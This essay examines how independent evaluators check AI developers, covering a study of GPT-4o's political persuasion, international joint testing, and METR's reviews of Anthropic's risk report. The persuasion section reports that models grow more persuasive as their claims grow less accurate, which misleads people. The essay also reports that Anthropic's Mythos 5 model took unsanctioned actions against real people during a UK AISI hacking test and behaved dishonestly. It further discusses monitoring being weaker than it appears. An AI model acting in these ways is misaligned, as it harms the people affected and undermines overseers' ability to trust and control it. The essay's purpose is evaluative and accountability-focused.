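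Reading a message from GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 6.1 points, and talking with it moved them by 2.9 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. The researchers then studied what makes models more persuasive.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | +0.4 |
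| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | +2.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open-weight models) | +2.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different later training | +3.5 |

The fourth method raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive model without a developer's permission. Greater persuasion also came with lower accuracy. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination they could identify, which moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

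The study is limited because its participants were paid volunteers from an online platform, and few people outside a survey will spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot. It had 42,357 participants, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. The University of Oxford's announcement gives a figure of nearly 77,000 because it counts people again each time they took part.

Five of the ten authors were affiliated with UK AISI. Two of them, Hackenburg (then a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute) and Summerfield (one of the two senior authors), also listed Oxford. The other five authors came from Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford, and MIT. David Rand, the other senior author, was at MIT and also had a post at Cornell.

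| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Designing the experiments | Two people with UK AISI and Oxford posts, and three from other universities |
| Training the models | One with both posts, one from UK AISI only, one from Stanford |
| Analysing the data | One with both posts, one from LSE, one from Stanford |
| Ethics review | Oxford, MIT and a board at UK AISI |
| Money and computing | The Leverhulme Trust, the British science ministry and Isambard-AI |

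Because of the university tie, two of the three people who analysed the data had no post at the institute, and two outside ethics committees were involved. These are better safeguards than a second affiliation alone, because an outside analyst who disagreed with the result could have refused to sign the paper. The researchers also registered their main analyses in advance, which made it harder to change the question after seeing the results. They marked the analyses they added later, such as the separate estimates for models that the developers had tuned themselves.

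Three ethics bodies reviewed the experiments, and the researchers still posted a preprint about two months after the last data came in, so more reviewers don't always mean delay. Hackenburg's case also shows that a doctoral student can lead a government testing project and publish the results.

The study was an easy test of independence, however. The closed models were already on the market, so no developer had to grant early access, and the findings did not embarrass any minister. They were less welcome to OpenAI, since in one experiment more than 30% of the claims made by its large GPT-4.5 model were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for the much older GPT-3.5. But the ministry had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI. The study shows what a university tie adds when everyone is willing to publish, but not what would have happened if the ministry had objected.

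### Repeating the work

Outsiders can check the persuasion study more thoroughly than most government evaluations, because its code and aggregated data are public and anyone can rerun the statistics. The researchers withheld the raw conversations to protect participants' privacy, so outsiders cannot read the arguments or check the accuracy ratings of the 466,769 claims against them. The study relied mainly on a language model to rate accuracy, though the model's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

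A complete replication would also be affordable. Paying a hypothetical £3 for each of the 76,977 participations would cost about £231,000, roughly half an average grant from UK AISI's Alignment Project. A smaller experiment could test the main findings for much less.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) reported similar findings in a companion study in Nature, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* treats the two studies as a pair showing that conversations with AI can shift political attitudes. This support is only partly independent, because Hause Lin and David Rand co-wrote both studies. Hackenburg and colleagues had also predicted that AI could outdo elite human persuaders because it can produce large amounts of information quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested this against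 competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive.

Replication is much harder for confidential tests, where outsiders have neither the model nor the questions. Shared software helps a little, because a second team can run a published test in the same way as the first. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing framework. But a fault in the shared software would affect both teams, and their agreement would make the wrong answer look more certain.

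### Joint tests by the international network

The international network of testing institutes offers a check that does not rely on dual affiliation. If several governments run the same test, one minister cannot easily suppress the result, and disagreements between the teams reveal mistakes in the method. The network ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025.

The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Australia drew on researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). A government without a large testing office can therefore take part by borrowing people from a public laboratory, much as dual affiliation would allow.

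The same three countries led the third exercise, which tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports.

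These exercises were meant to improve methods, not to judge whether a particular model was safe. The AI Security Institute lists Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain as participants in the third test. The United States, whose companies make most of the leading closed models, is the only one of the network's ten members not listed. A joint test without the Americans could still use public models, but it would be a weak check on a model that only American testers had seen.

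The network later dropped "safety" from its name and, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, refocused on the science of evaluation. The American centre hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025, where they discussed automated tests. NIST (2026) wrote that the preliminary consensus reflected many of the centre's own efforts, and that the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. A government that wants its companies to succeed abroad has a stake in how strict the shared tests are. Other members have interests too, and the American centre has at least stated its own publicly.

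Two parties with opposed interests can sometimes check each other better than allies can. For example, during a hacking test run by UK AISI in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model acted against real people. The institute had reason to blame the model, and Anthropic had reason to blame the institute's open internet connection. On 23 October 2026 they published separate analyses of the same runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) points to the test conditions, but it also accepts that the model took unsanctioned actions and calls its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic had little to gain from this admission, so it is stronger evidence than the institute's word alone.

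### METR and Anthropic's risk report

An outside reviewer can also examine a developer's own safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report also contains a review of this argument by Claude, but this is not an outside review because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

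Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

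METR's reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which includes examples that the company left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell its readers this but could not show them the examples.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it did neither, and after the company commented, METR made only minor edits and changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such criticism. But under these terms, the public would have learned of a damaging review only if the company permitted it.

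From 15 October, six METR staff received access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. It can still redact confidential information.

In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

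METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This finding was published even though it was uncomfortable for Anthropic.

METR could publish less of its evidence when it had closer access to a company. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, which relied on a single document. In its spring assessment of four developers, METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The difference may be partly due to the subject, since details of how a company speeds up its research are more valuable to its rivals than details of how it monitors its agents. But evaluators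 with the deepest access are likely to see the information that companies most want to protect.

METR's independence is also open to question. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has granted. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

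The comparison with accountants is fair, and the same standard would exclude many professors, who trained or have worked with the researchers they would be judging. But reviewers do not necessarily favour their friends, and METR published at least three judgements in 2026 that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. The point about revocable access is more serious, but it also applies to UK AISI and CAISI.

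Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even a perfectly independent reviewer would have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor can check a company's accounts against agreed rules, but a reviewer of AI risk has to rely on judgement, and other researchers cannot learn from that judgement unless they can see the evidence behind it. In METR's November assessment, even METR and Anthropic researchers who had seen the evidence were significantly unsure how to interpret it.

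A second reviewer with the same access could check whether METR's conclusions follow from the redacted evidence. A professor could do this under the same confidentiality terms, perhaps through a post at a public institute. Readers would then have two verdicts to rely on, and the second would be most useful if it disagreed with the first.
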